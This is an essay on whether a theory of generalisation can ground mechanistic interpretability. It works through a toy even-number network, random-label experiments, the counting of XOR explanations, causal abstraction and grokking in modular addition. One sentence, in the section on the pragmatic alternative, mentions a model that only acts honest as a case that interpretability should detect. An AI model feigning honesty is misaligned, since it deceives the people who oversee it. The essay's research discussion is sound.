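# Mechanistic explanations of generalisation: can a mathematical theory of learning ground interpretability?

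## Generalisation, mechanisms and explanations: the basic notions

Generalisation, in machine learning, is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. A neural network trained on fifty thousand labelled photographs can usually label a new photograph correctly, but there is no accepted theory of why. Mechanistic interpretability is a separate field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Its researchers have identified many procedures inside networks, mostly without a theory of why training produces them or why they work on new inputs. Some researchers now want to ground interpretability in a mathematical theory of learning. The basic terms are easier to learn from a toy problem than from photographs.

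### A network that sorts even numbers from odd ones

The toy problem is deciding whether a whole number is even. The *training data* are 800 of the numbers from 0 to 999, each with its correct label, "even" or "odd". The remaining 200 numbers, 100 even and 100 odd, are the *test data*, which are not used in training.

The digits of a number must first be encoded as switches. Each decimal place has ten switches, one per digit, and all ten are off in any place the number does not use. For 47, only the "7" switch in the units place and the "4" switch in the tens place are on. Numbers of up to four digits need forty switches. The smallest possible network attaches one adjustable number, a *weight*, to each switch, adds up the weights of the switches that are on, and outputs "even" if the total is above zero and "odd" if not. Practical networks stack many such sums in layers, with a simple non-linear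 step after each, and have millions or billions of weights. The values passed between layers, called *activations*, change with every input, whereas the weights are fixed after training.

Training is the process that sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list everything that goes into it: an architecture (the pattern of sums and non-linear steps), data, a *loss* (a number that measures how bad the outputs are on the training data), and a rule for updating the weights from some random starting point. The usual rule is *gradient descent*:

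θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights before a step, θ′ is the list after it, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Each step therefore moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats the step many thousands of times. Simon and colleagues point out that none of this is hidden, since anyone running the training can record every weight at every step. The result is hard to understand because so many weights change together in complex ways.

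In the toy network, one can follow the process by hand. Each even number in the training data raises the weights of its switches, and each odd number lowers the weights of its own. The "4" switch in the tens place belongs to about as many even numbers as odd ones, so the changes to its weight roughly cancel. The "7" switch in the units place belongs only to odd numbers, so its weight falls steadily. After enough steps, the units place has five clearly positive weights and five clearly negative ones, the tens and hundreds hardly matter, and the network computes its output from the last digit.

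### Three procedures that fit the same data

The last-digit rule is only one way to get all 800 training numbers right. Another is a lookup table that stores the 800 numbers with their labels and outputs "odd" for any other number.

The toy network can also easily learn a last-digit rule that fails on numbers with more than three digits. No training number has a thousands digit, so the thousands switches are never on, the slope of the loss for their weights is zero at every step, and those weights keep their random starting values. Suppose the units weights have settled at +1 and −1, and the weight of the "4" switch in the thousands place started at +3. The total for 4,721 is then −1 + 3 = 2, and the network outputs "even". It does the same for every number from 4,000 to 4,999, so it is wrong on half of them.

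| Procedure | Error on the 800 training numbers | Error on the 200 test numbers | Error on 4,000 to 4,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Last-digit rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Last-digit rule that breaks above three digits | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. The lookup table has a gap of 50 percentage points, and both last-digit rules have a gap of zero when tested on numbers below 1,000. A model with a small gap can still be a bad model. For example, a program that always outputs "odd" has a gap of zero because it is wrong half the time on both the training numbers and new ones.

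*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the formal theory for philosophers. In this theory, error on new data means the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same source as the training examples. A fresh example may repeat a training example. This almost never happens with photographs, but it would with a pool of 1,000 numbers, so the table counts errors on the held-out numbers only. Performance on data from the same source is *in-distribution* generalisation. Numbers above 999 come from a different source, so performance on them is *out-of-distribution* generalisation. The lookup table fails at both, while the rule that breaks above three digits fails only out of distribution, so no test on numbers below 1,000 would reveal the fault.

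The *function* that a network computes is the pairing of inputs with outputs, and its *mechanism* is the internal procedure that produces the pairing. One can find out whether a number is even by looking at its last digit, or by dividing it by two and checking for a remainder. These two mechanisms compute the same function. The two last-digit rules are more worrying, because their outputs agree on every number that anyone is likely to test but differ later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives this as one of its main reasons for looking inside models, since two models may behave the same under test while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on a brittle shortcut. In the toy network, the stray +3 is easy to find by looking at the weights.

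### The random-label experiment

A lookup table fits the training data just as well as the last-digit rule, so why would training arrive at the rule? The classical answer is based on *capacity*, roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit any data. A class with little capacity cannot fit noise, so if one of its models fits the training data, that is good evidence of a real pattern. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the theorems that turn this idea into a guarantee of a small generalisation gap.

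Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that answer directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 held out. They first trained a network on it in the ordinary way. Then they replaced the label of every training image with one drawn at random, which left no relation between images and labels to learn, and trained the same architecture again with the same settings.

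The network was a small version of Inception, an image classifier, with 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. In the two runs compared here, the researchers switched off the usual *regularisers*, which discourage overfitting, for example by penalising large weights. With the true labels, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the held-out ones. With random labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but its 9.78% on the held-out ones was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Only the labels differed between the runs, yet the gap between training and held-out accuracy grew from about 14 points to about 90.

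Fitting the noise lengthened training by only a small constant factor. When the researchers randomised some of the labels, the network still fitted the training set perfectly, whatever the proportion, but its error on held-out images rose steadily towards 90% as more labels were randomised. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random training labels but classified 0.11% of held-out images correctly.

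They also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can memorise any labelling of n distinct inputs, where d is the number of values that describe each input. For 800 numbers and forty switches, that comes to 1,640 weights. The network is in effect a lookup table made of sums. It uses d weights to turn each input into a single value, and these weights are chosen so that no two training inputs get the same value. Each of n internal units has a threshold just below one of these values and activates only for inputs whose values exceed it. The input with the lowest value activates a single unit, whose weight is chosen to give the right output. The next input activates that unit and one more, whose weight makes up the remaining difference, and so on in order of value.

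The experiment shows only that the architecture's capacity does not by itself explain generalisation. The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same architecture, so any measure of capacity that depends on the architecture alone has the same value in both, and cannot explain why the gap was 14 points in one run and 90 in the other. With the same settings, gradient descent also reached a solution that fits pure noise, which counts against the natural reply that it reaches only a small, simple part of what the architecture can express.

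This does not contradict the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, the theorems guarantee generalisation when capacity is low but do not cover high capacity, so a high-capacity model may still generalise for some other reason. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the result should never have looked mysterious. A model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still have a soft preference for simple solutions, and he shows that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method with no layers to train, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly while generalising reasonably well. He makes a good case that the phenomenon is not peculiar to neural networks and that other long-standing generalisation bounds (mathematical upper limits on the error on new data) cover it. But his account relies on the preference to explain generalisation, and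 we still have to find out what preference a given network has and where it comes from.

This is called *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learning method favour one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. With the true labels, memorising and the last-digit rule both bring the training error to zero, so the inductive bias determines which of them training finds. If the 800 numbers had been labelled by coin toss, no last-digit rule would fit them and a network could only memorise.

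### Looking inside a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability starts with an already trained network. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for work to count as mechanistic. It has to study the model's internals, not only its inputs and outputs, and it has to support causal claims through *interventions*, which means deliberately changing the internals and observing the effect on the output.

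Suppose a larger network has learned to recognise even numbers, and we run it on 46 and on 47. We then copy one activation from the run on 46 into the run on 47, which researchers call *patching*. If the output flips from "odd" to "even", the output depends on something that activation carries. Deleting an activation, or *ablation*, is a cruder version of the same test. Researchers need such interventions because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. A simple classifier trained on the activations, called a probe, might recover the tens digit of every input perfectly, even though patching the tens digit would never change the output. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a corresponding shift in research questions, from whether a network encodes some property, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm leads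 from the input to the behaviour.

Researchers look for *features* and *circuits*. A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate quantity, that the network represents in its activations, such as "the last digit is even". Looking for a feature in a single neuron (one unit in a layer) often fails. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Many researchers therefore look for features as directions, meaning fixed combinations of many neurons. One popular hypothesis, *superposition*, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one computation. In the toy network, it consists of the ten units-place switches, their weights and the final sum. Researchers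 have recovered nearly the whole procedure in a few small networks, most famously in one trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock.

None of this work, by itself, explains why training produced the circuit. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that philosophers already distinguish opacity about what a trained model has learned from opacity about how it learned it. They connect the puzzle of generalisation more closely with the second kind, and deliberately leave open whether understanding a model requires understanding its generalisation.

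### Three senses of grounding

"Grounding" interpretability in a theory of generalisation can mean at least three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

A theory could *supply definitions*, since the field's central terms are still loose. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. The two definitions need not pick out the same objects. Simon and colleagues observe that the field also has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and they list a formal definition of features among the open problems for a theory of training. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models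 from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve. That figure is rough, since the researchers spot-checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. Only about a fifth of the papers were on mechanistic interpretability.

A theory could also *justify assumptions*. Simon and colleagues name four that interpretability relies on: features are directions, features and circuits are located in particular parts of the network, only a few of them matter on any one input, and complex computations are built from simpler ones. Barez and colleagues say that the field's core hypotheses, including superposition and the hypothesis about directions, still lack rigorous proof, and they cite counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a direction. A theory would justify such an assumption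 by deriving it from the data and the update rule, along with the conditions under which it fails. The toy network allows a small derivation of this kind. The pushes cancel on the tens weights but not on the units weights, so we can tell where the mechanism will be before looking.

Finally, a theory could *yield predictions*, preferably numerical ones that could turn out false. Simon and colleagues judge that interpretability remains largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. A numerical prediction would resemble the calculation that the stray +3 causes an error of exactly 50% on the numbers from 4,000 to 4,999, which one can do from the weights without running the network on any of those numbers. That calculation uses no theory of training, so success in one sense of grounding need not bring success in the others.

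## The argument that interpretability needs a theory of generalisation

Suppose a researcher finds the ten units-place weights in the toy network and reports that it sorts numbers by their last digit. Why would anyone want a theory of learning on top of that? The argument that interpretability needs one has four premises:

1. When a network succeeds on new inputs, the cause of its success lies in its mechanism.
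2. The network's behaviour, together with present methods of finding circuits, leaves open which mechanism it has.
3. A theory of which solutions training selects would narrow down the candidate mechanisms, or would define the units in which to describe them.
4. Such a theory can reach the level of detail at which interpretability researchers ask their questions.

The argument needs Premise 1 to mean that the cause of a network's successes is compact enough to describe and accounts for many of them at once, as the last-digit rule does. A network might instead succeed through thousands of unrelated shortcuts, each of which works for a few inputs. Every success would still have a cause, which is nearly trivial because a network's outputs come from its computation, but there would be no single mechanism of generalisation to find. Modular addition is a good test case because researchers know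 the mechanism. They can also test whether a known mechanism predicts where a network will fail on new kinds of input.

Premise 3 holds for the toy network, where we know from the update rule, before seeing any weights, to look at the units place. For real networks, there are several rival accounts of what training selects, based on compression, the geometry of the loss and the dynamics of training, and each needs its own test.

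Premise 4 is easy to overlook. A theory could predict the toy network's test error to three decimal places without identifying the digits the network uses, and such a theory would be of little use to interpretability researchers. This is an open concern about *learning mechanics*, a proposed theory of training modelled on physics, which predicts aggregate properties of networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, instead tries to deduce a network's average behaviour from its weights.

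That leaves premise 2. If it is false, researchers can find the mechanism by inspecting the network directly, and the case for a theory becomes much weaker.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested by brute force whether the explanation of a network is *identifiable*. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine a single set of values for its parameters. By analogy, the explanation of a network is identifiable if only one explanation meets interpretability's own criteria. The team trained networks small enough for a program to list the candidate explanations.

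Their main example is a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, called gates. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". A mechanistic explanation has to state which gates the network uses and which units compute them.

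The researchers first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them, which is how much of the field works. Their program tested every sub-network by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left. It found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, it looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate that fit the unit's actual activations. It found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

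The researchers list all 24 readings of one circuit in a second XOR network of the same size, which helps to explain where such numbers come from. If P and Q are the two units just before the output, then on one reading the output unit computes "not P" and ignores Q. On another, it computes "Q and not P".

| Inputs | P | Q | "not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
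| exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (no input gives this state) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two readings differ only when P and Q are both 0, and no input ever puts the network in that state. An experimenter can create it by patching P from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1), and the output then counts against one of the readings. So some of the 45,543 explanations remain candidates only because nobody intervened on the network.

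Méloux and colleagues also tried a strategy that uses interventions. They started from a candidate formula for XOR and searched for groups of units whose activations could represent the formula's intermediate values. They tested each group with an *interchange intervention*. In this test, they ran the network on a base input, replaced the group's activations with those from another input, and compared the output with what the formula gives after the same swap of the corresponding intermediate value. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

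On the first network, the researchers tried only two formulas. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the units with a perfect score. On the second network, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a fixed depth, and four fitted. Interventions therefore ruled out most of the 56 formulas but did not narrow them down to one.

Widening the two middle layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the formula-first one. These are undercounts, because the program skipped the densest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one formula-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

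One can object that a network with two binary inputs is a poor model of larger networks, because it has only four possible inputs and many explanations can fit so few cases. The paper offers some support for this. When the researchers trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, after which there was no significant change. Richer tasks seem to allow fewer explanations, which is a reason to hope that a large model trained on varied data would also have fewer. But the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should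 explain why, which seems fair.

The researchers found that sparsity, one measure of simplicity, did not single out one explanation. They ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit. That depends on whether the number of units measures anything that matters to training. A theory of generalisation could help by supplying a measure of simplicity that comes from the learning process instead of the interpreter's taste.

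### Causal abstraction and its limits

The interchange test comes from *causal abstraction*, a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The algorithm is a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. For the even-number problem, the algorithm might find the last digit, set a variable to "yes" if that digit is even, and output the variable. The algorithm abstracts the network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's states so that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

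A translation has to locate each variable somewhere in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe this step with an *alignment map* φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activations h of a layer in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are reserved for each variable of the algorithm. The interchange intervention then becomes

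h′ = φ⁻¹( swap( φ(h_base), φ(h_source) ) )

where "swap" replaces the coordinates reserved for one variable in the base run with those from the source run. The network continues its computation from h′ as if nothing had happened. In a method called *distributed alignment search*, gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

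The choice of φ is a hypothesis about how networks represent features. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, each variable has to occupy particular neurons. Most researchers choose a rotation, which lets variables lie along directions that involve several neurons. But the definition of causal abstraction permits any invertible function, however complicated.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this freedom makes the notion empty, because any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of a network that solves it, at least for interventions that swap in values from runs on real inputs. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, and that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. They also assume that at every layer some setting of the activations would produce each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in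 the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

Because every input produces distinct activations, the activations identify the input. A sufficiently intricate φ can map them to whatever value the algorithm would hold at that point. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to activations that yield the required output. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to give each input distinct activations and be able to produce the required outputs.

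The researchers also trained such maps, because a proof that one exists does not show that anyone would find it in practice. In one experiment they used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and a task in which the model must complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a non-linear φ, the algorithm matched perfectly at every model size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights. These models were untrained, so their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task at all.

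A similar problem arose in a smaller network trained to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation, equal or unequal. With rotations, the match to the expected algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to reveal something about where the network keeps its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were kept.

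Not every algorithm could be mapped onto the network in practice. One that copies the first item and then computes the answer in one step stayed near 50% with every kind of map, though Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too weak.

The theorem does not apply to work that restricts φ to rotations, but the conclusions of that work then depend heavily on the restriction, which needs to be justified. The experiments hint that it is. In the largest Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose over training roughly as the model learned the task, while the score with the most powerful map was nearly perfect throughout. The researchers lean towards seeing this as support for linear representation, but admit that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. A theory that derived linear features from the training process would supply that argument, and this is the most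 concrete use for a theory that premise 3 suggests.

The researchers also suggest that an interpretation should itself have to generalise. When they trained the map φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. It had fitted its training data without capturing anything that carried over to the new names. Requiring interpretations to generalise can therefore rule out at least some bogus ones without any theory of how the network learned. Bogus interpretations can still pass weaker tests, since the same maps succeeded on new sentences when the names were familiar.

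### Is there a true explanation to find?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that generalises already contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call this the *ur-explanation*, and in their view the interpreter's job is to extract it. They therefore reject the conclusion one might draw from the discussion above, that a network has no single true mechanism, only more and less convenient descriptions.

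This lets them define a stricter standard than matching outputs. An explanation E is *explanatorily faithful* to a model M, over some distribution of data, to the extent that the intermediate values E gives for each layer closely match M's activations there. Two programs that find even numbers by different methods can produce the same outputs, but at most one of them will match the toy network step by step.

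The definition gives the field a target and shows that faithfulness can mean more than agreement in behaviour. It is less useful for choosing between rival explanations. "Not P" and "Q and not P" are consistent with the same activations on every input, so matching activations on the data cannot separate them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe faithfulness as a match of causal structure at each stage, and under that description the patching experiment would count as evidence. But an exact copy of the network would be perfectly faithful and explain nothing, so they want explanations that compress the network in a way people can understand.

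At this point their view depends on two further things. One is a choice of how closely the values must match, and by what measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that this choice depends on the interpreter's purposes, and that every method rests on theoretical assumptions. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool that splits activations into candidate features. Anyone who uses it has already accepted that features are directions and that few of them are active at once, even though the tool can look free of assumptions.

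The other is what they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its weak form is that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a system such as a neural network, given time and good tools. If networks rely heavily on concepts that no human could grasp, a faithful explanation might exist but be useless. They regard the principle as a precondition for the field but don't argue that it is true. So their account makes premise 2 more precise without refuting it. There may well be one true mechanism, but present methods may still fail to identify it.

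### Calls for a mathematical foundation

For some years, mathematicians and interpretability researchers have asked for better foundations. Becker-Kahn (2023), in *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, argues that reliable interpretability of large models may need a much more general theory of deep learning than we have now. He expects that theory to look unpromising at first, and compares it to algebraic topology, the branch of mathematics that assigns algebraic quantities to shapes. Algebraic topology starts from intuitive ideas about holes and spheres, then requires long and tedious work on details such as how to define the boundary of a triangle, and only afterwards produces tools that work on shapes nobody has studied before. On this view, early theorems about toy networks should not be dismissed because they seem remote from the questions people care about.

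Becker-Kahn himself raises three doubts about premise 4. Mathematics is slow compared with engineering, so a theory may be out of date before it is finished, and he describes the project as a bet on there being plenty of time. Mathematicians also tend towards questions that suit their methods, which may not be the ones interpretability researchers need answered. His deepest doubt is about the analogy with physics, since nature may have some property that makes it open to mathematical description and that a large trained network lacks. A commenter on the essay raised a different doubt, that existing mathematics may be enough, and pointed out that a well-known analysis of language-model circuits needed only ordinary tensor algebra.

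Many researchers in the field want conceptual work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has 29 authors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from several universities. They include Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop causal abstraction, and Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory.

More recently, a pure mathematician has joined the call for a theory. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal for work related to number theory, then announced that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. In his Time essay *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding the theoretical foundation of a technology precisely and reproducibly. Statements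 like these show that serious people feel the lack of a theory, but they are weak evidence that a suitable one exists.

### The pragmatic alternative

The argument assumes that interpretability should aim at the true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues describe an alternative: an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control a network, even if other explanations do too. This standard had already come up in a dispute over distributed alignment search. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had warned that the method's interventions can activate a dormant pathway, which plays no part when the network runs normally, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that its explanations still allowed them to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour.

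In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this attitude into a research strategy in the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda had co-written the list of open problems with 28 others at the start of that year. His team had since moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They argued that researchers should start from a concrete problem, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks where success is easy to check, without waiting for a full theory.

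This view has considerable merit. If all 159 mappings of the XOR network let someone flip its output on demand, a person who only wants to flip the output need not choose between them. Practical tasks also guard against self-deception. A perfect interchange score on a network with random weights looks like understanding, but anyone who tried to use it for a practical task would quickly find that it isn't. A pragmatist can therefore accept premise 2 and still deny that it matters.

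Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, responded the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks full understanding is most useful when a model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, for example that it is honest or that it is only acting honest. He also expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than techniques tuned to current ones.

I take the crux to be whether success on tasks that people can check is a good guide to cases that they can't.

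Tests on numbers below 1,000 were no guide to how the toy network with the stray +3 would behave on larger numbers. The pragmatist can reply that we should test four-digit numbers too, but that requires knowing in advance which new inputs to worry about.

Gao's answer does not depend on a theory of generalisation either. He and his colleagues have trained language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has few connections and the circuits are smaller and easier to follow. This approach narrows the candidates by changing the network, whereas advocates of a theory want to do so by working out which solutions training tends to produce.

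## Modular addition: a case where the mechanism of generalisation is known

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Researchers can explain in detail how a network trained on this task gets new inputs right, and several groups have also studied why training produces that procedure. The case is therefore relevant to two premises of the argument for a theory of learning. The first is that a network's successes have one compact cause, and the second is that we would know which mechanism to expect if we knew what training selects.

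### Generalisation that comes late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of arithmetic operations. A transformer is the architecture behind today's language models, and its *attention heads* move information from one position in the input to another. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to learn how the numbers are related from the equations alone.

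In their main example, the researchers trained a network on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly every training equation right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-out equations hardly rose above chance until about 100,000 steps, and came close to 100% only after nearly a million. The researchers called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training data made up 25–30% of the table, cutting it by 1% lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. With *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, networks needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of some networks trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a ring.

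### The algorithm, worked by hand

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 and found that it uses the ring to perform addition as rotation.

Let P be the modulus and k a whole number called the *frequency*. The network represents a number a by the point at angle 2πka/P on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrapping round takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

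score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

and outputs the answer with the highest score. The cosine is 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and less than 1 otherwise, so the right answer earns the maximum from every frequency.

Take P = 7 and the sum 3 + 6. The ordinary total is 9, so the right answer is 2.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
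| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to put the right answer, 2, ahead, with a score of 1 against 0.62 for its neighbour, 3. Adding a second frequency lowers the neighbour's total to 0.40, and a third lowers it to −0.50, while the right answer's total rises to 3. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency gives a lead of less than 0.002. Nanda and colleagues point out that at frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so using both frequencies rules it out.

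The network receives a and b separately, so it has to combine their angles somehow. It does so with two identities from school trigonometry, where w stands for 2πk/P:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

At k = 1, the number 3 is the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 6 is the point (0.62, −0.78). The identities combine them into (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. The last layer then compares this point with the point for each candidate answer, which requires only a weighted sum.

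The procedure works on pairs outside the training data because the weights store one point per number at each frequency, and nothing about particular pairs. When the network trains on 30% of the pairs, each number appears as the first term in about 34 of them and as the second term in about as many, which gives plenty of equations to fix its position. The identities hold for any two angles, so the network can combine the points for a new pair by the same rule it uses for the training pairs. A lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair, so one built from the training data would have no answer for the other 70%.

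### Finding the algorithm in the weights

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it represents each number by an *embedding* of 128 values. They trained it with weight decay on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, and its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

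The Fourier transform writes any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves. There are 56 possible frequencies, and weights with no structure would use all of them. The embeddings had large components at only six, and the later parts of the network made substantial use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The researchers called these the *key frequencies*. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

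They then fitted the scoring formula to the network's outputs, with one adjustable coefficient for each key frequency, and it explained 95% of the variation. This test is far more demanding than any possible on the previous section's XOR network, which has only four possible inputs. With five coefficients, the formula had to fit 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million numbers.

The researchers also ran ablations, because a good fit could still be a by-product of some other procedure. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while deleting any of the others did no harm. Deleting nearly everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get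 by giving every answer the same probability.

The improvement after deletion is the most convincing of these results. If the explanation had left out something the network needed, deleting it should have made the network perform worse.

### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to define two *progress measures*, quantities that change gradually during the long period of grokking when test accuracy is flat, before it suddenly rises. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are left in the outputs, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It is low for a network that has memorised those pairs, because such a network hardly needs the key frequencies.

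| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; test loss and restricted loss stay high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; training loss and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, and the sum of squared weights drops sharply |

The rise in excluded loss during circuit formation means that the network increasingly depends on the key frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. It builds the general algorithm over about 8,000 epochs while its test loss hardly changes. Test performance improves sharply later, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm on new pairs.

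These measures can be computed only after training, because they depend on the finished network's key frequencies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the final mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Circuit efficiency

The memorised table and the Fourier algorithm both fit the training pairs perfectly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the network switches from the table to the Fourier algorithm because the algorithm produces larger logits for the same parameter norm.

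Their argument starts from the training objective:

total loss = classification loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

The second term is weight decay. It contains ‖θ‖, the *norm* of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, and α sets its strength. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the classification loss by raising the right answer's score further above the others. That usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If two circuits both solve the training set, training should favour the more *efficient* one, meaning the one that produces larger scores from the same norm. (Weight norm is only one way of measuring the simplicity of a solution. Others are the length of a program and singular learning theory's learning coefficient.)

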